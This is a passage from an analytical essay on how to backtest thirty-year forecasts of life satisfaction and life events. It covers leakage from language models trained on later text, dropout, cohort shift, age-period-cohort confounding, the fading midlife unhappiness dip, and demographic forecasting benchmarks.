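The eleven thirty-year tests provide less evidence than eleven independent tests would, because they overlap. Their origins run from 1984 to 1994 and their outcomes from 2014 to 2024, so all eleven include the twenty years from 1994 to 2014. If those years were unusually calm, that made every one of the tests unusually easy.

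The overlap between forecasts matters most for errors shared by everyone in the panel. Suppose national satisfaction drifts by an independent random amount each year and the model does not predict this drift. Forecasts that start a year apart then share 29 of their 30 years of drift. Averaging all eleven forecasts reduces the variance of the shared error by only 12%, so they are equivalent to about 1.14 independent tests. Panels in other countries would help somewhat, to the extent their histories differ.

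### New people, the same history

Many tests of life-course models avoid the shortage of history by splitting the data by person instead of by date. Liu and colleagues did this with LifeSentence, the language model that continues German life histories. They randomly assigned 52,485 of their 65,606 people to training and the other 13,121 to testing.

Suppose a test history stops in 1988 and the model has to continue it. The training data show how thousands of other Germans lived through the 1990s, including who lost their jobs after reunification and how late people were marrying, which nobody knew in 1988. Splitting the data by date would remove this information. For example, the modeller could train on what the panel had recorded by 2000 and forecast the years to 2020. The strictest design would also keep some people out of training altogether, since a deployed model will mostly make forecasts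 for people it wasn't trained on.

Splitting the data randomly by person tests whether a model can predict outcomes for new people who lived through the same history. This is the right test for filling gaps in old records, but it omits the hardest part of forecasting, which is predicting outcomes in a period that no training example has reached.

LifeSentence did well on the measures used to test it. Over an average of 23 years, the overlap between forecast and actual event types was 0.627, against 0.528 for the best of the other models. This measure divides the number of event types that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. If a woman's real future contains a marriage, a birth, a new job and a diagnosis, and the forecast has a divorce instead of the diagnosis, three of the five event types appear in both lists, so the overlap is 0.6. The measure ignores dates, order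 and repetition. When Liu and colleagues also counted how often each type of event occurred, the overlap fell to 0.437, against 0.275 for the next-best model.

The skill behind these figures is hard to judge because the comparison included five other trained models but no simple benchmark, such as the typical life of a German of the same sex and birth year. At least one of the five models kept repeating the same few events. When asked only for the type of the next event, LifeSentence was right in 61.6% of cases and a standard machine-learning method in 58.2%. LifeSentence had a clearer advantage in timing, getting both the event and the person's age right in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the standard method.

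Liu and colleagues also report that accuracy was consistent for people born in every decade from the 1930s to the 2000s, which they take as a sign that the model learned general patterns. But a random split also puts people from all those decades into the training data. Training on people born before 1970 and forecasting the lives of those born later would be a more convincing test, because relationships that hold in one cohort may not hold in the next. And since LifeSentence gives one future per person with no calibrated uncertainty, the test cannot show whether the model is more confident about the forecasts that turn out right.

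*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced life2vec, the forerunner of this work. Life2vec used Danish official records on the health, work, income and location of millions of people, and predicted deaths and answers to personality questions better than earlier methods. Official records don't depend on people's memory or willingness to be interviewed, but these covered about a decade, so they can't support a backtest over thirty years.

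### Events that people recalled and events that researchers assigned

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a person's history stops at age 18 and the forecast covers about 55 years. The data end in 2020, so this person was 18 by about 1965, nearly two decades before the panel existed. The data for the early part of this "future" must come from what the person told interviewers later.

Recalled histories differ from histories recorded at the time. People forget short jobs and misdate separations, and they may make their accounts neater than the events were, which would make their lives look more predictable. Recalled histories also exclude anyone who died before the panel could recruit them, so nobody in the data who was 18 in 1965 died in 1975. A model trained on such histories will predict almost no deaths among young adults in the 1960s and 1970s.

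Liu and colleagues assigned some events by rule instead of taking them from respondents. When the records did not show that someone had drawn a pension earlier, they assigned a retirement at 67. A model can learn this rule and be credited with forecasting the retirement, although the rule isn't based on when the person stopped working. Using 67 also involves some hindsight, because the normal pension age in Germany was 65 until a reform passed in 2007 began to raise it.

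Both problems are fixable. A stricter backtest would score only events that interviewers recorded as they happened, not those that researchers filled in.

The life satisfaction results need even more care, because the model filled in the scores from a complete list of events. It reproduced the drop in satisfaction that tends to follow a diagnosis. But when it estimated someone's satisfaction at 40, the list could include their divorce at 45 and their illness at 60, so it was reconstructing scores rather than forecasting them. To test forecasting, researchers would have to stop the list at 40 and have the model estimate satisfaction at 60. They could check those estimates against the panel's existing yearly satisfaction scores.

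### Language models trained on later text

Splitting the panel by date would still leave one source of hindsight in LifeSentence. Liu and colleagues built it by further training a general language model from 2025, but the lives it had to forecast ended by 2020. Text from 2025 covers reunification, the financial crisis, the pandemic and decades of social change. The individual histories are confidential, so the model is unlikely to have memorised anyone's life. The hindsight comes from knowledge of the period and published findings from the panel itself. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a related uncertainty. When the model reproduces the income gap between men and women, they can't tell how much comes from the panel and how much from stereotypes in the earlier training text.

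Telling a model to disregard what happened after 1994 does not reliably work. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which language models predicting share returns appeared to use later information even when told not to. Researchers can also mask names and other clues, which reduces leakage but may remove part of the meaning. In a life history, the calendar year is the clue most worth masking, but a forecaster needs it because leaving school in 1945 was very different from leaving it in 1995.

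The cleaner remedy is to train a language model from scratch on text written before the forecast origin. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve such models, with cutoffs at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The instructions and examples used in the last stage of training also came from documents of the right year, to keep out later information. The project then measured the effect of leakage on predicting share returns from news headlines. Models whose training text covered the outcome period gained an extra 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) per standard deviation. Nobody has published a comparable figure for life satisfaction. It might be smaller, since the text contains share prices but not panel members' answers.

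Models limited to text from before 2014 are too recent for this purpose, because their first thirty-year forecasts can't be scored until the 2040s. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a model whose text ends in 1999, which leaves more than two decades for testing. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses only text from 1976 to 1995, so a thirty-year test from its cutoff has just become possible. It excludes older text because words change meaning. The paper's example is "running a program", which once meant organising an event and later meant executing computer code.

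Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are weaker than models without one, because less text is available from earlier years. The gap may be closing. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with yearly cutoffs from 2013. These models performed nearly as well as leading open models of similar size, though they still trailed on several tasks. The shortage of digital text is much worse for a 1995 cutoff.

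If a date-limited model forecasts worse than a current one, it could be because it lacks hindsight or because it is less capable. Comparing it with an unrestricted model of about the same size, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* recommends, gives a rough estimate of how much of the difference comes from hindsight. Even a clear result would be evidence about a way of building forecasters, not about the larger model that a developer releases in 2026.

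### People who leave and people who die

A backtest can only score forecasts for people who were still answering the survey when the outcome was due. Suppose a model forecasts a wellbeing score of 7 for each of 1,000 people. After twenty years, 600 of them still take part, and their average score is 7.0. The other 400 have dropped out and would have averaged 6.0. The model appears to have no bias, although it overestimated the whole group's wellbeing by an average of 0.4 points.

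The usual correction for dropout gives more weight to people who stayed in the study but resemble those who left. If half of the unemployed men dropped out and everyone else stayed, each remaining unemployed man would count twice. The correction fails if the unemployed men who left were the ones whose lives were going worst.

Selecting people by how long they stayed in the data is also a form of leakage. A researcher who keeps only those with complete records up to 2024 has used information from 2024 to decide whom to forecast in 1994. Liu and colleagues required at least ten recorded events per person. That minimum is sensible for training, but a person with six events by age 18, where the model's input stops, is in the test only because at least four more followed. So a model can learn that eventful futures are the norm. A proper backtest would select people using only what was known at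 the forecast origin.

Death needs different treatment from other missing data, because someone who died at 52 has no satisfaction at 60 that a better survey could have recorded. If the modeller drops people who died, the score covers only survivors, and a forecast of "7 at age 60" means "7, if she lives". It is clearer to forecast both the probability that she reaches 60 and her satisfaction if she does, and to score each forecast. Combining them into one number would require deciding how an early death compares with a dissatisfied old age, which no dataset can settle.

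### Death rates, and hindsight in the choice of method

Demographers can test their forecasts against far more history, because governments have counted births and deaths for generations. Their experience shows what backtesting can achieve under good conditions.

The most widely used method for forecasting mortality is the Lee-Carter model, which Lee (2004) describes in *Quantifying Our Ignorance*. It expresses the logarithm of the death rate at age x in year t as a(x) + b(x)k(t), where a(x) is the usual pattern of mortality by age, k(t) is a single index of how high mortality is that year, and b(x) is how strongly mortality at age x varies with that index. Demographers forecast by extending only k(t), which they treat as a steady trend plus random yearly steps. The random steps give a probability distribution for the forecast.

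Lee and a colleague, Tim Miller, later tested how well the method would have worked if demographers had used it in earlier years. The stated probabilities described the errors quite well, but the longer forecasts tended to underestimate how much life expectancy would rise, both in the United States and in several other countries.

Even this careful test contained some hindsight. Lee recalls that in the mid-1960s people widely believed US life expectancy had reached its natural limit. A forecaster at that time would probably have chosen a model in which progress levelled off. Lee and Carter designed theirs in the late 1980s, after seeing that their index had fallen in almost a straight line since 1900. The test withheld the data after 1965 from the model, but the people who chose the model's form had already seen them. Anyone who designs a wellbeing model today and backtests it on the years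 from 1984 to 2024 has the same problem, because they already know which circumstances turned out to matter in that period.

*Backtesting Stochastic Mortality Models* (Dowd, Cairns and colleagues, 2010) tested six models on the death rates of men in England and Wales. The models passed most of the tests. Five performed about equally well, but the sixth produced unstable forecasts. The range of likely outcomes widened when the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the models' estimated parameters. Forecasters who want to look precise may be tempted to leave this uncertainty out.

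*The Cairns-Blake-Dowd Model* (2008), an earlier talk by three of the same researchers, describes two ways of moving the forecast origin. One keeps the target fixed, for example by forecasting death rates in 2004 from data up to 1980, then up to 1981, and so on. This shows how forecasts of the same outcome improve as it approaches. The other keeps the horizon fixed, forecasting 1985 from data up to 1980, then 1986 from data up to 1981, which shows whether a method works in different periods. A wellbeing backtest could use both. In the mortality data, no model was clearly the best because yearly noise hid the finer differences between them, and all of them had trouble when the trend changed.

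A backtest can also check whether a model's stated ranges contain the real outcome as often as they should. In *Backtesting stochastic mortality models by prediction interval-based metrics*, Scognamiglio and Marino (2022) measure how often the real death rate falls inside a model's range and how wide the range is on average. Both measures are necessary because a range can be wide enough to be always right but useless, such as a forecast that a woman's life satisfaction will be between 0 and 10 on a scale of 0 to 10. They compared seven models on men and women in five countries, and again no model was best everywhere.

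### Births, and methods that win at one horizon and lose at another

The largest of these demographic backtests is about family size. Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018), in *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, grouped women by country and year of birth, hid the data from a cutoff age between 20 and 39 onward, and used each method to forecast the average number of children the women would have by 40. They tested 20 methods on 1,096 groups from 29 countries, using data from 1891 to 2013.

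Their benchmark, "freeze rates", assumes that women at each age will go on having children at the latest observed rate for that age. It is the demographers' version of "no change". Only four methods consistently beat it:

| Method | Half of errors below | 90% of errors below | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myrskylä and colleagues (simple extrapolation) | 0.8% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Schmertmann and colleagues (Bayesian) | 0.9% | 7.1% | 2.7% |
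| De Beer (simple extrapolation) | 1.0% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Ševčíková and colleagues (Bayesian) | 1.1% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Freeze rates | 1.6% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Lowest-ranked method | 7.2% | 42.8% | 15.1% |

(Errors are percentages of the real number of children. The Bayesian methods borrow information from other countries.)

For women who have two children on average, an error of 1.6% is about 0.03 children. The errors are this small partly because the averages include easy cases as well as hard ones. For women aged 39, for example, most of their children have already been born, and the forecast covers only one more year.

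The results by age matter more for long-range forecasting. When the women were over 30, so that less than ten years remained, simple extrapolation was up to 40% more accurate than freeze rates. When they were under 25, with more than fifteen years to go, it mostly had no advantage and often did worse. The method of Ševčíková and colleagues showed the opposite pattern: it was particularly accurate for the youngest women, and had little or no advantage for those over 35. Somebody who chose a method for its accuracy over the last few years of childbearing would have picked the wrong one for the long forecasts. (Age and horizon change together here, so the test can't separate the effect of a longer wait from that of having seen less of the women's lives.)

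Only eight of the 20 methods gave ranges, and these were less reliable than the forecasts. Six of the eight methods were substantially overconfident, one gave ranges that were much too wide, and only the method of Schmertmann and colleagues was reasonably well calibrated.

The ranking has a selection problem. The 20 methods came in 162 variants, and the final comparison included only the best-performing variant of each, which makes the chosen variants look better than they are. If twenty variants are equally good and chance alone gives their R² scores a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of them will beat the average by about 0.04. That would hardly matter in the fertility data, where the gap between good and bad methods is huge, but it would matter a great deal for life outcomes, where Cantrell and colleagues found a median skill of 0.01. Their study guarded against this problem by choosing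 each model on some families and scoring it on others. The equivalent in a backtest over time is to choose the variant on early origins, fix it, and score it only on outcomes that arrived later. Forty years of data contain too few later outcomes to do this with a thirty-year horizon.

Bohk-Ewald and colleagues do not extend their findings to long-term forecasts, because the data series are too short. Their longest forecasts covered twenty years and concerned the average number of children per woman, which officials can calculate by counting births. Even over that period, the best methods made large errors in eastern Germany, where births fell to unprecedented lows after reunification, and in Algeria, where the average fell from more than eight children per woman to two between the 1970s and the 2000s. Neither past trends nor the experience of other countries provided a basis for predicting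 such changes.

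## When later generations differ from earlier ones

The woman who is 30 in 2026 was born in 1996, but the youngest people who have reported their satisfaction at 60 were born around 1966. A model trained on real thirty-year outcomes therefore has to make predictions for someone born about thirty years after the people it learned from. This gap grows with the length of the forecast, so a five-year forecast for her can use data on people born in 1991, who grew up in much the same conditions.

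Cohort shift is a change between cohorts that makes a relationship learned from one cohort inaccurate for another. A backtest can reveal only shifts that have already happened.

### Three things that can change

Let X be a person's circumstances, W how well their life is going, and R their answer on the 0 to 10 scale. The probability of finding a particular combination in a cohort is

P(X) × P(W | X) × P(R | W, X),

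where the bar means "given". Any of the three factors can differ between cohorts.

The first factor, P(X), describes the mix of people in a cohort. Suppose that in an older cohort 70% of people were married at 30 and averaged 7.4 for wellbeing, while the unmarried averaged 6.8, so the whole cohort averaged 7.22. If only 40% of a later cohort are married at 30 and nothing else differs, its average is 7.04. A model that takes marriage into account predicts both averages correctly, while one that predicts the old average for everyone is 0.18 points too high for the later cohort.

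Reweighting, the usual correction for dropout, also works here. Each unmarried person in the older cohort counts twice (60/30) and each married person counts 0.57 times (40/70). As with dropout, reweighting can't correct for differences the survey didn't record, and it needs enough people in the older cohort who resemble the new ones. *Temporal trends in late-life depressive symptom trajectories* (2026), a study that followed older people in Stockholm for 19 years, notes that more people now survive illnesses that used to be fatal, so later cohorts of old people may include more who are frail. Their average mental health could look worse even if no individual was worse off than a similar person would have been before.

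The second factor, P(W | X), is the relation between circumstances and wellbeing. If staying single becomes easier, unmarried 30-year-olds in the later cohort might average 7.2 instead of 6.8. The model would still predict 7.04 for the cohort, but the true average would be 7.28. Reweighting can't fix this, because the error is in the model's estimate of unmarried people's wellbeing, not in the mix of people. *Temporal and gender heterogeneity* (2026) found such a change in China. Among people born before 1949, those who exercised reported much higher wellbeing than those who didn't, and the difference generally narrowed in later cohorts. A model trained on the oldest group would overestimate this difference in most of the younger ones.

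The third factor, P(R | W, X), describes how people rate their lives. If the later cohort judges more strictly, they might give a 6.7 to a life that earlier cohorts would have given a 7. Surveys record X and R but never W, so a stricter scale and a worse life look the same in the data. A forecast scored against survey answers could fail even though it was right about how people's lives would go.

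### Age, period and cohort

Before researchers can say what has changed between cohorts, they have to establish how much of a difference is due to cohort. When 25-year-olds in a survey are less satisfied than 60-year-olds, the reason could be their age or the cohort they were born into. When answers change from one survey year to the next, the reason could also be events that affect everybody at once, called period effects. These explanations are difficult to separate because birth year equals calendar year minus age, so nobody can vary one while holding the other two fixed.

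Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, set out the algebra. If all three effects are straight lines, the average answer is

μ + α(age) + π(period) + γ(cohort).

Since calendar year is age plus birth year, this equals

μ + (α + π)(age) + (π + γ)(cohort).

The data determine the two sums in brackets. The first, α + π, is how a cohort's answers change as it gets older. The second, π + γ, is how answers at a given age change from one cohort to the next. But adding the same number to both α and γ and subtracting it from π leaves both sums unchanged, so infinitely many combinations of the three fit the data equally well. More data don't help. *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects* (2025) points out that the problem would remain even if researchers followed the same people for years or observed the whole population.

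Suppose each cohort's satisfaction stays level as it ages, and 30-year-olds are 0.2 points less satisfied each decade than the 30-year-olds before them. At least three explanations fit (effects are in points per decade, and the woman answers 7 today):

| Explanation | Age | Period | Cohort | Forecast at 60 if all trends continue | Forecast if the period trend stops now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
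| Later cohorts are less satisfied | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Times are getting worse, but ageing helps | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Some of each | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 |

A forecaster who simply extends every trend can ignore the problem, because all three explanations lead to the same forecast. The problem matters when a forecaster asks whether a trend will last, as anyone forecasting thirty years ahead should.

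Bends in the lines are easier to identify than slopes. If satisfaction falls steeply among the young and levels off later, the data can reveal that bend under this additive model, but not the age at which satisfaction is lowest. For example, an age curve of 0.001 × (age − 50)² has its low at 50. Adding a slope of 0.02 points a year moves the low to 40, and adding a slope of 0.06 moves it to 20, so that satisfaction rises throughout adult life. With matching changes to the period and cohort slopes, all three versions fit the data equally well.

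Researchers who want a single answer must add an assumption. Some leave out one of the three effects, which amounts to assuming it is zero. A method by the economists de Ree and Alessie allows for good and bad years but assumes they follow no long-run trend. Hierarchical models treat cohorts and periods as random draws from wider distributions. Fosse and Winship object that such models impose their constraints implicitly and can give very different results when their set-up changes slightly. The choice of assumption can change the conclusion. When *Beyond age and generations* (2025) assumed only that personality changes with age in a certain direction, several differences that psychologists had attributed to cohorts looked more like period effects.

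Fosse and Winship prefer to state a range and see what follows. In the example above, suppose the period trend lies between −0.1 and +0.1 points a decade. Then the age effect must also lie between −0.1 and +0.1, and the cohort effect between −0.3 and −0.1. Anyone who accepts this range can conclude that later cohorts are less satisfied.

### The midlife peak in unhappiness

For years, the finding that people are least happy in middle age seemed to be one of the safest for a wellbeing model to learn. Blanchflower, Bryson and Xu (2025), in *The declining mental health of the young*, count more than 600 replications since 2008 of a U-shape in which wellbeing falls until about age 50 and then recovers. Worry, stress and depression rose until midlife and then fell.

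Some researchers never accepted that life satisfaction follows a U-shape with age. Glenn (2009) argued that birth cohort was the only clearly appropriate control variable, and found nothing close to a U in American data when he used it alone. Kratz and Brüderl (2021), in *The Age Trajectory of Happiness*, called the pattern a myth produced by poor causal reasoning. Chaudhuri and Piper (2025), in *Order out of chaos*, tried to settle the question by running 750 versions of the analysis on British and German panels from 1996 to 2021. Life satisfaction fell between ages 18 and 50 in all 750 British versions and 686 of the German ones. It rose between 51 and 70 in 585 of the British versions and 650 of the German ones.

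The results from the 750 versions are good evidence that the choice of control variables doesn't create the midlife low, but weaker evidence about ageing. The equation behind them has no term for calendar year, and a further analysis uses de Ree and Alessie's assumption that period effects have no trend. Although the versions differ in almost everything else, they all rely on an assumption about period effects that the data can't test. The choice of years also mattered a good deal. With only the German interviews from 1996 to 2000, some versions showed satisfaction rising with age up to 50.

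The pattern then changed. Blanchflower and colleagues used a US health survey, with more than 400,000 interviews a year, that asks people on how many of the past 30 days their mental health was not good. They classed people who answered 30 as in despair. For Britain, they used a household panel and counted people who scored more than 23 out of 36 on a distress questionnaire.

| Group | Share in despair, start | Share in despair, end |
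|---|---|---|
| US women under 25 | 3.2% (1993) | 9.3% (2023–24) |
| US men under 25 | 2.5% (1993) | 6.6% (2023–24) |
| US adults of all ages | 3.6% (1993) | 6.6% (2023–24) |
| UK women aged 18–24 | 4.4% (2009) | 12.7% (2021) |
| UK men aged 18–24 | 2.3% (2009) | 6.4% (2021) |

Despair among people over 45 changed much less. The hump was still visible in both countries in the data for 2009 to 2018, but from 2019 on, despair declined with age. Blanchflower and colleagues then found that distress also declined with age in online survey data collected from 44 countries between 2020 and 2025. Distress affected 13.7% of people aged 18 to 24 and 0.9% of those aged 65 to 74.

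From 2011 to 2015, Americans aged 45 to 54 were 1.3 percentage points more likely to be in despair than those under 25, after allowing for sex, education, race, employment and other differences. From 2016 to 2024, people aged 45 to 54 were 1.0 point less likely to be in despair than those under 25. A model trained on the earlier data would have predicted the wrong group to be worse off in the later period, and its estimate of the gap would have been off by more than two points, when only about 6% of adults were in despair.

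A model that followed trends would not have escaped. The table below extends a straight line, fitted to the published yearly figures for American women under 25 from 1993 to 2015:

| Year | Forecast | 95% range | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.9% | 4.7–7.0% | 6.5% |
| 2017 | 5.9% | 4.7–7.1% | 6.9% |
| 2018 | 6.0% | 4.8–7.2% | 8.9% |
| 2022 | 6.3% | 5.0–7.6% | 10.8% |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 5.1–7.6% | 9.3% |

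Someone checking this forecast after two years would have found both outcomes inside the range. The third year's outcome was outside it, as were all the later outcomes in the table. The 23 years of history contained no rise like the one that followed.

Even specialists who had the data were slow to notice the change. In *The Global Decline in the Mental Health of the Young*, Blanchflower describes pooling 8.4 million American answers from 1993 to 2019 and finding the expected hump, with a peak at age 53. Pooling many years increases the sample, but it also averages a new pattern with an old one. A machine-learning model trained on all available years has the same weakness.

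### How far the midlife case goes

*Life Satisfaction in Western Europe and the Gradual Vanishing of the U-shape* examines life satisfaction rather than despair or distress, using surveys of 21 countries going back to 1973. The U-shape has vanished there too, but the pattern that replaced it differs between countries. Life satisfaction now rises with age in 13 mostly northern countries, including Germany and the UK. It falls with age in six southern ones, including Italy and Spain, partly because youth unemployment has dropped since 2015 and the young have become more satisfied. Yet Blanchflower and colleagues found that distress also falls with age in Italy and Spain. A forecaster there who treated distress as the reverse of satisfaction would have corrected a life satisfaction model in the wrong direction.

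Evidence from outside the US and the UK also starts late. The 44-country data begin in 2020, so they cannot show that the age pattern used to be different in the other 42 countries. Blanchflower and colleagues reasonably infer that the same change happened there, but those data don't test this. *The Global Flourishing Study*, which covers 22 countries, found life satisfaction "more J-shaped than U-shaped" with age, and cites other evidence of a change. *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures* (2026) warns that satisfied people may be more likely to answer surveys at older ages, which would make late life look better than it is.

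Most of these surveys compare different people of different ages. *Illbeing Among the Young in Europe* (Blanchflower, Bryson and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and reports that wellbeing also rises with age when the same people's answers are compared over time. The panel covers only 2020 to 2025, and the effects of age and period are especially hard to separate over so few years because every participant aged through the same pandemic and recovery.

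Nobody has settled what caused the rise in despair, which began before the pandemic. Blanchflower and colleagues discuss several possible causes, including lasting effects of the 2008 recession, underfunded mental health care and smartphones. They think recent natural experiments show that smartphone and internet use harms young people's mental health. A forecaster in 2005 could not have had data on how smartphones affect teenagers.

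Forecasters don't yet know whether today's young people will stay unhappy as they age. About 9.3% of American women under 25 are in despair. If the change belongs to their cohort, they will follow the old age pattern from that starting point, and roughly 10.6% will be in despair at 45 to 54. If it is a new effect of age, they will follow the new pattern, and the figure will be about 8.4%. Both estimates use the age gaps above, which are for men and women together, and can be checked in the 2050s.

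Udayanga (2026), in *Generational differences in mental health and drivers of youth mental health decline*, found that differences between birth cohorts accounted for more of the variance in mental health in British and Australian panels than differences between periods did. People born from 1995 on entered adulthood with worse mental health than earlier cohorts. Their mental health recovered somewhat after age 20 in Australia but not in the UK. However, Udayanga separated cohort from period effects with a hierarchical model, and acknowledges simulations in which such methods produce conflicting results from identical data. The difference between the countries after age 20 is more informative for a forecaster, because it suggests that poor mental health in early adulthood need not persist to the same degree everywhere.

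### When a 7 stops meaning 7

Part of the change might be in how people answer survey questions rather than in how well their lives are going. *The generational happiness switch in Norway* describes how Norwegians over 60 became the happiest adults while the young became the least happy. It raises the possibility that a culture of introspection and therapeutic self-understanding explains some of the decline. A 20-year-old who has learned to notice and name anxiety may report more of it than a 20-year-old in 1995 who felt the same.

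Standard analyses of life satisfaction assume that people treat the steps between numbers as equal, that one person's 7 means the same as another's, and that a 7 means the same in different years. Long-range forecasts depend most on the third assumption. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) interviewed people at length about how they choose their answers, and argue that none of these assumptions can be taken for granted.

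People's memories offer one way to test whether they have changed how they use a wellbeing scale. Suppose a man answered 6 last year and answers 6 again now, but says that his life has improved. Either he misremembers how last year felt, or his life now has to be better for him to answer 6. Kaiser (2021), in *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, used remembered satisfaction in this way on British panel data. Circumstances that changed how satisfied people were typically also changed how they used the scale, in the same direction. The effects on scale use were particularly strong for unemployment and widowhood. A model's estimate of how widowhood changes people's answers therefore combines its effect on satisfaction with its effect on scale use.

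In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) applied the idea to the Easterlin paradox, the observation that people in countries that grow richer don't report being much happier. They compared Americans' current ratings with their ratings of the past, and used the differences to estimate how the scale had shifted. After this correction, American wellbeing rose substantially from the 1950s to the early 2000s, about in line with GDP, health and education. If they are right, a model that correctly forecast flat ratings would have missed a large improvement in people's lives.

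The correction depends on the accuracy of people's memories, which the same two economists had earlier found to be biased. In several national surveys, Prati and Senik (2022) compared remembered happiness with what people had said at the time. On average, people understated their past happiness and overstated how much their lives had improved. Suppose Americans answered 7 in both 1990 and 2000, but in 2000 remembered 1990 as a 6. Life got better by a point if the scale shifted, but not if they misremembered. The size of the corrected rise depends on how well the model separates these two explanations, so it is better to treat it as one scenario than as ground truth.

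Kaiser also co-wrote the best-known defence of these numbers, a 2022 paper in *PNAS* called "The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings". He and the economist Andrew Oswald followed people in Britain, Germany and Australia over several decades, with about 700,000 observations. The less satisfied people were with their job, partner or neighbourhood, the more likely they were to leave soon afterwards, and the relation was nearly linear. A single number about feelings predicted these moves better than a set of economic and social variables combined.

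Dissatisfied people leave their jobs more often than satisfied ones, which suggests that satisfaction ratings mean something, but not that they keep the same meaning for decades. If everybody born after 1990 rated the same quality of life half a point lower than earlier generations did, the pattern would still hold. A better test would be to compare how often people who answer 5 today leave their jobs with how often people who answered 5 in 1995 did. Even that comparison would need care, because leaving a job or a marriage has become easier or harder for reasons unrelated to how people feel.

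### Four cohorts are four observations

Cohort shift also limits how much certainty a large dataset can provide. Suppose a model has forecast the life satisfaction of four past cohorts, with mean errors (forecast minus outcome) of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.1 points. How wrong might it be about a fifth?

The average of the four errors is 0.025, and their standard deviation is 0.22. For one new cohort, the standard error of the prediction is 0.22 × √(1 + 1/4), or 0.25, where the 1/4 accounts for uncertainty about the average. The standard deviation is also a rough estimate because it comes from only four cohorts, so a 95% interval needs a multiplier of 3.18 (from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom) instead of 1.96. The interval is 0.025 ± 0.79, so the model's mean error for the fifth cohort could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to +0.8 points.

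This calculation does not use the number of people. Suppose each cohort contains 10,000 people and individual errors have a standard deviation of 1.7 points. An analyst who treated all 40,000 as independent would calculate 1.96 × 1.7/√40,000 and report an interval of ±0.02, about fifty times too narrow. Adding people to each cohort would help little, because each cohort's mean error is already known well. Adding cohorts would narrow the interval more. With ten cohorts and the same spread, it would be ±0.53, though it could not fall below ±0.43 with any number of cohorts.

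Even ±0.8 is optimistic, because it assumes that the four errors are independent and that the fifth cohort is drawn from the same distribution. Neighbouring cohorts share much of their history, so their errors may be correlated, and the cohort that got smartphones as teenagers may not resemble any earlier one.

Cohort uncertainty hardly matters for one person's forecast. Adding a cohort standard error of 0.25 to an individual error of 1.7 gives √(1.7² + 0.25²), or 1.72, so a woman deciding whether to move can almost ignore it. It does matter to a government planning for millions of people, because an error that a whole cohort shares doesn't cancel out across them.

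### Testing across cohorts

A leave-one-cohort-out test produces errors like the four above. The modeller trains on three cohorts, forecasts the fourth, and repeats this until each has been left out once. This is a harder test than splitting people at random, but it can still be too easy. When people born in the 1960s are left out, the model may train on those born in the 1950s and the 1970s, so it only has to interpolate between them. A real forecast has no later cohort to train on. A stricter version trains only on earlier cohorts and uses only what was known at the forecast origin, but it allows fewer tests.

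The modeller can then plot the errors against the gap in birth years between the training cohorts and the test cohort. If the errors stay the same as the gap widens, the relations have been stable so far. If the model is 0.2 points too optimistic at a gap of ten years, 0.4 at twenty and 0.6 at thirty, something is drifting steadily, and the modeller can apply a correction that will work as long as the drift continues. If the errors go in both directions but grow larger, the relations may be wandering at random, in which case a typical error of 0.2 points at ten years becomes 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35, at thirty. The woman's forecast belongs at the thirty-year end of the plot, which has the fewest points.

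When a model's forecasts are inaccurate for a newer cohort, the simplest remedy is recalibration. The modeller replaces each forecast with a + b × (old forecast), choosing a and b to fit outcomes from the newer cohort. Changing a shifts all the forecasts up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. If b is above zero, people's ranking stays the same, so recalibration can't help if the wrong people have high forecasts. It also can't separate a change in people's wellbeing from a change in how they use the rating scale. If a cohort has begun to give lower ratings for the same level of wellbeing, recalibration will make the forecasts match its ratings but leave them further from its actual wellbeing.

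Forecasts based on earlier generations can substantially overestimate risk in later ones. In 2013, American heart associations published equations that estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years, based on studies that had all begun before 1990. DeFilippis and colleagues (2015), in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, tested the equations on 4,227 people from a study that recruited between 2000 and 2002. The equations predicted that 9.16% would have a heart attack or stroke, but 5.16% did. The predicted risk was 78% too high, even though the equations included age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking.

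A crude recalibration would multiply every risk by 5.16/9.16, or 0.56. Someone at 7.5%, the level at which guidelines then recommended considering a statin, would drop to 4.2%. Patients would stay in the same order, but many fewer would qualify for treatment. Some of the overprediction may be due to better prevention, including drugs that doctors prescribed because of a high risk score, and some may be due to differences in who joined the studies.

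Heart attacks are a favourable case because the outcome is well defined, the causes are better understood than those of a satisfying life, and the wait is ten years. Even so, the new cohort had to live through most of those ten years before anyone could recalibrate the equations for it, and the equivalent wait for forecasts like the woman's is thirty years.

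## How errors build up when a model predicts year by year

A modeller who wants a thirty-year forecast does not have to train on thirty-year outcomes. A yearly panel records thousands of one-year changes, and the newest are only a year old. A model can learn from them how people's lives tend to change between one interview and the next, then apply this thirty times in a row. Such a forecast is called a rollout. For the woman who is 30 in 2026, it works like this:

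1. From her history up to 2026, the model predicts her 2027, including her job, relationships, health and satisfaction.
2. It adds this prediction to her history as though it had happened, and predicts 2028.
3. It repeats this until it reaches 2056.

A direct forecast covers the thirty years in one step, without predicting the years between. The modeller trains the model on pairs of answers given thirty years apart.

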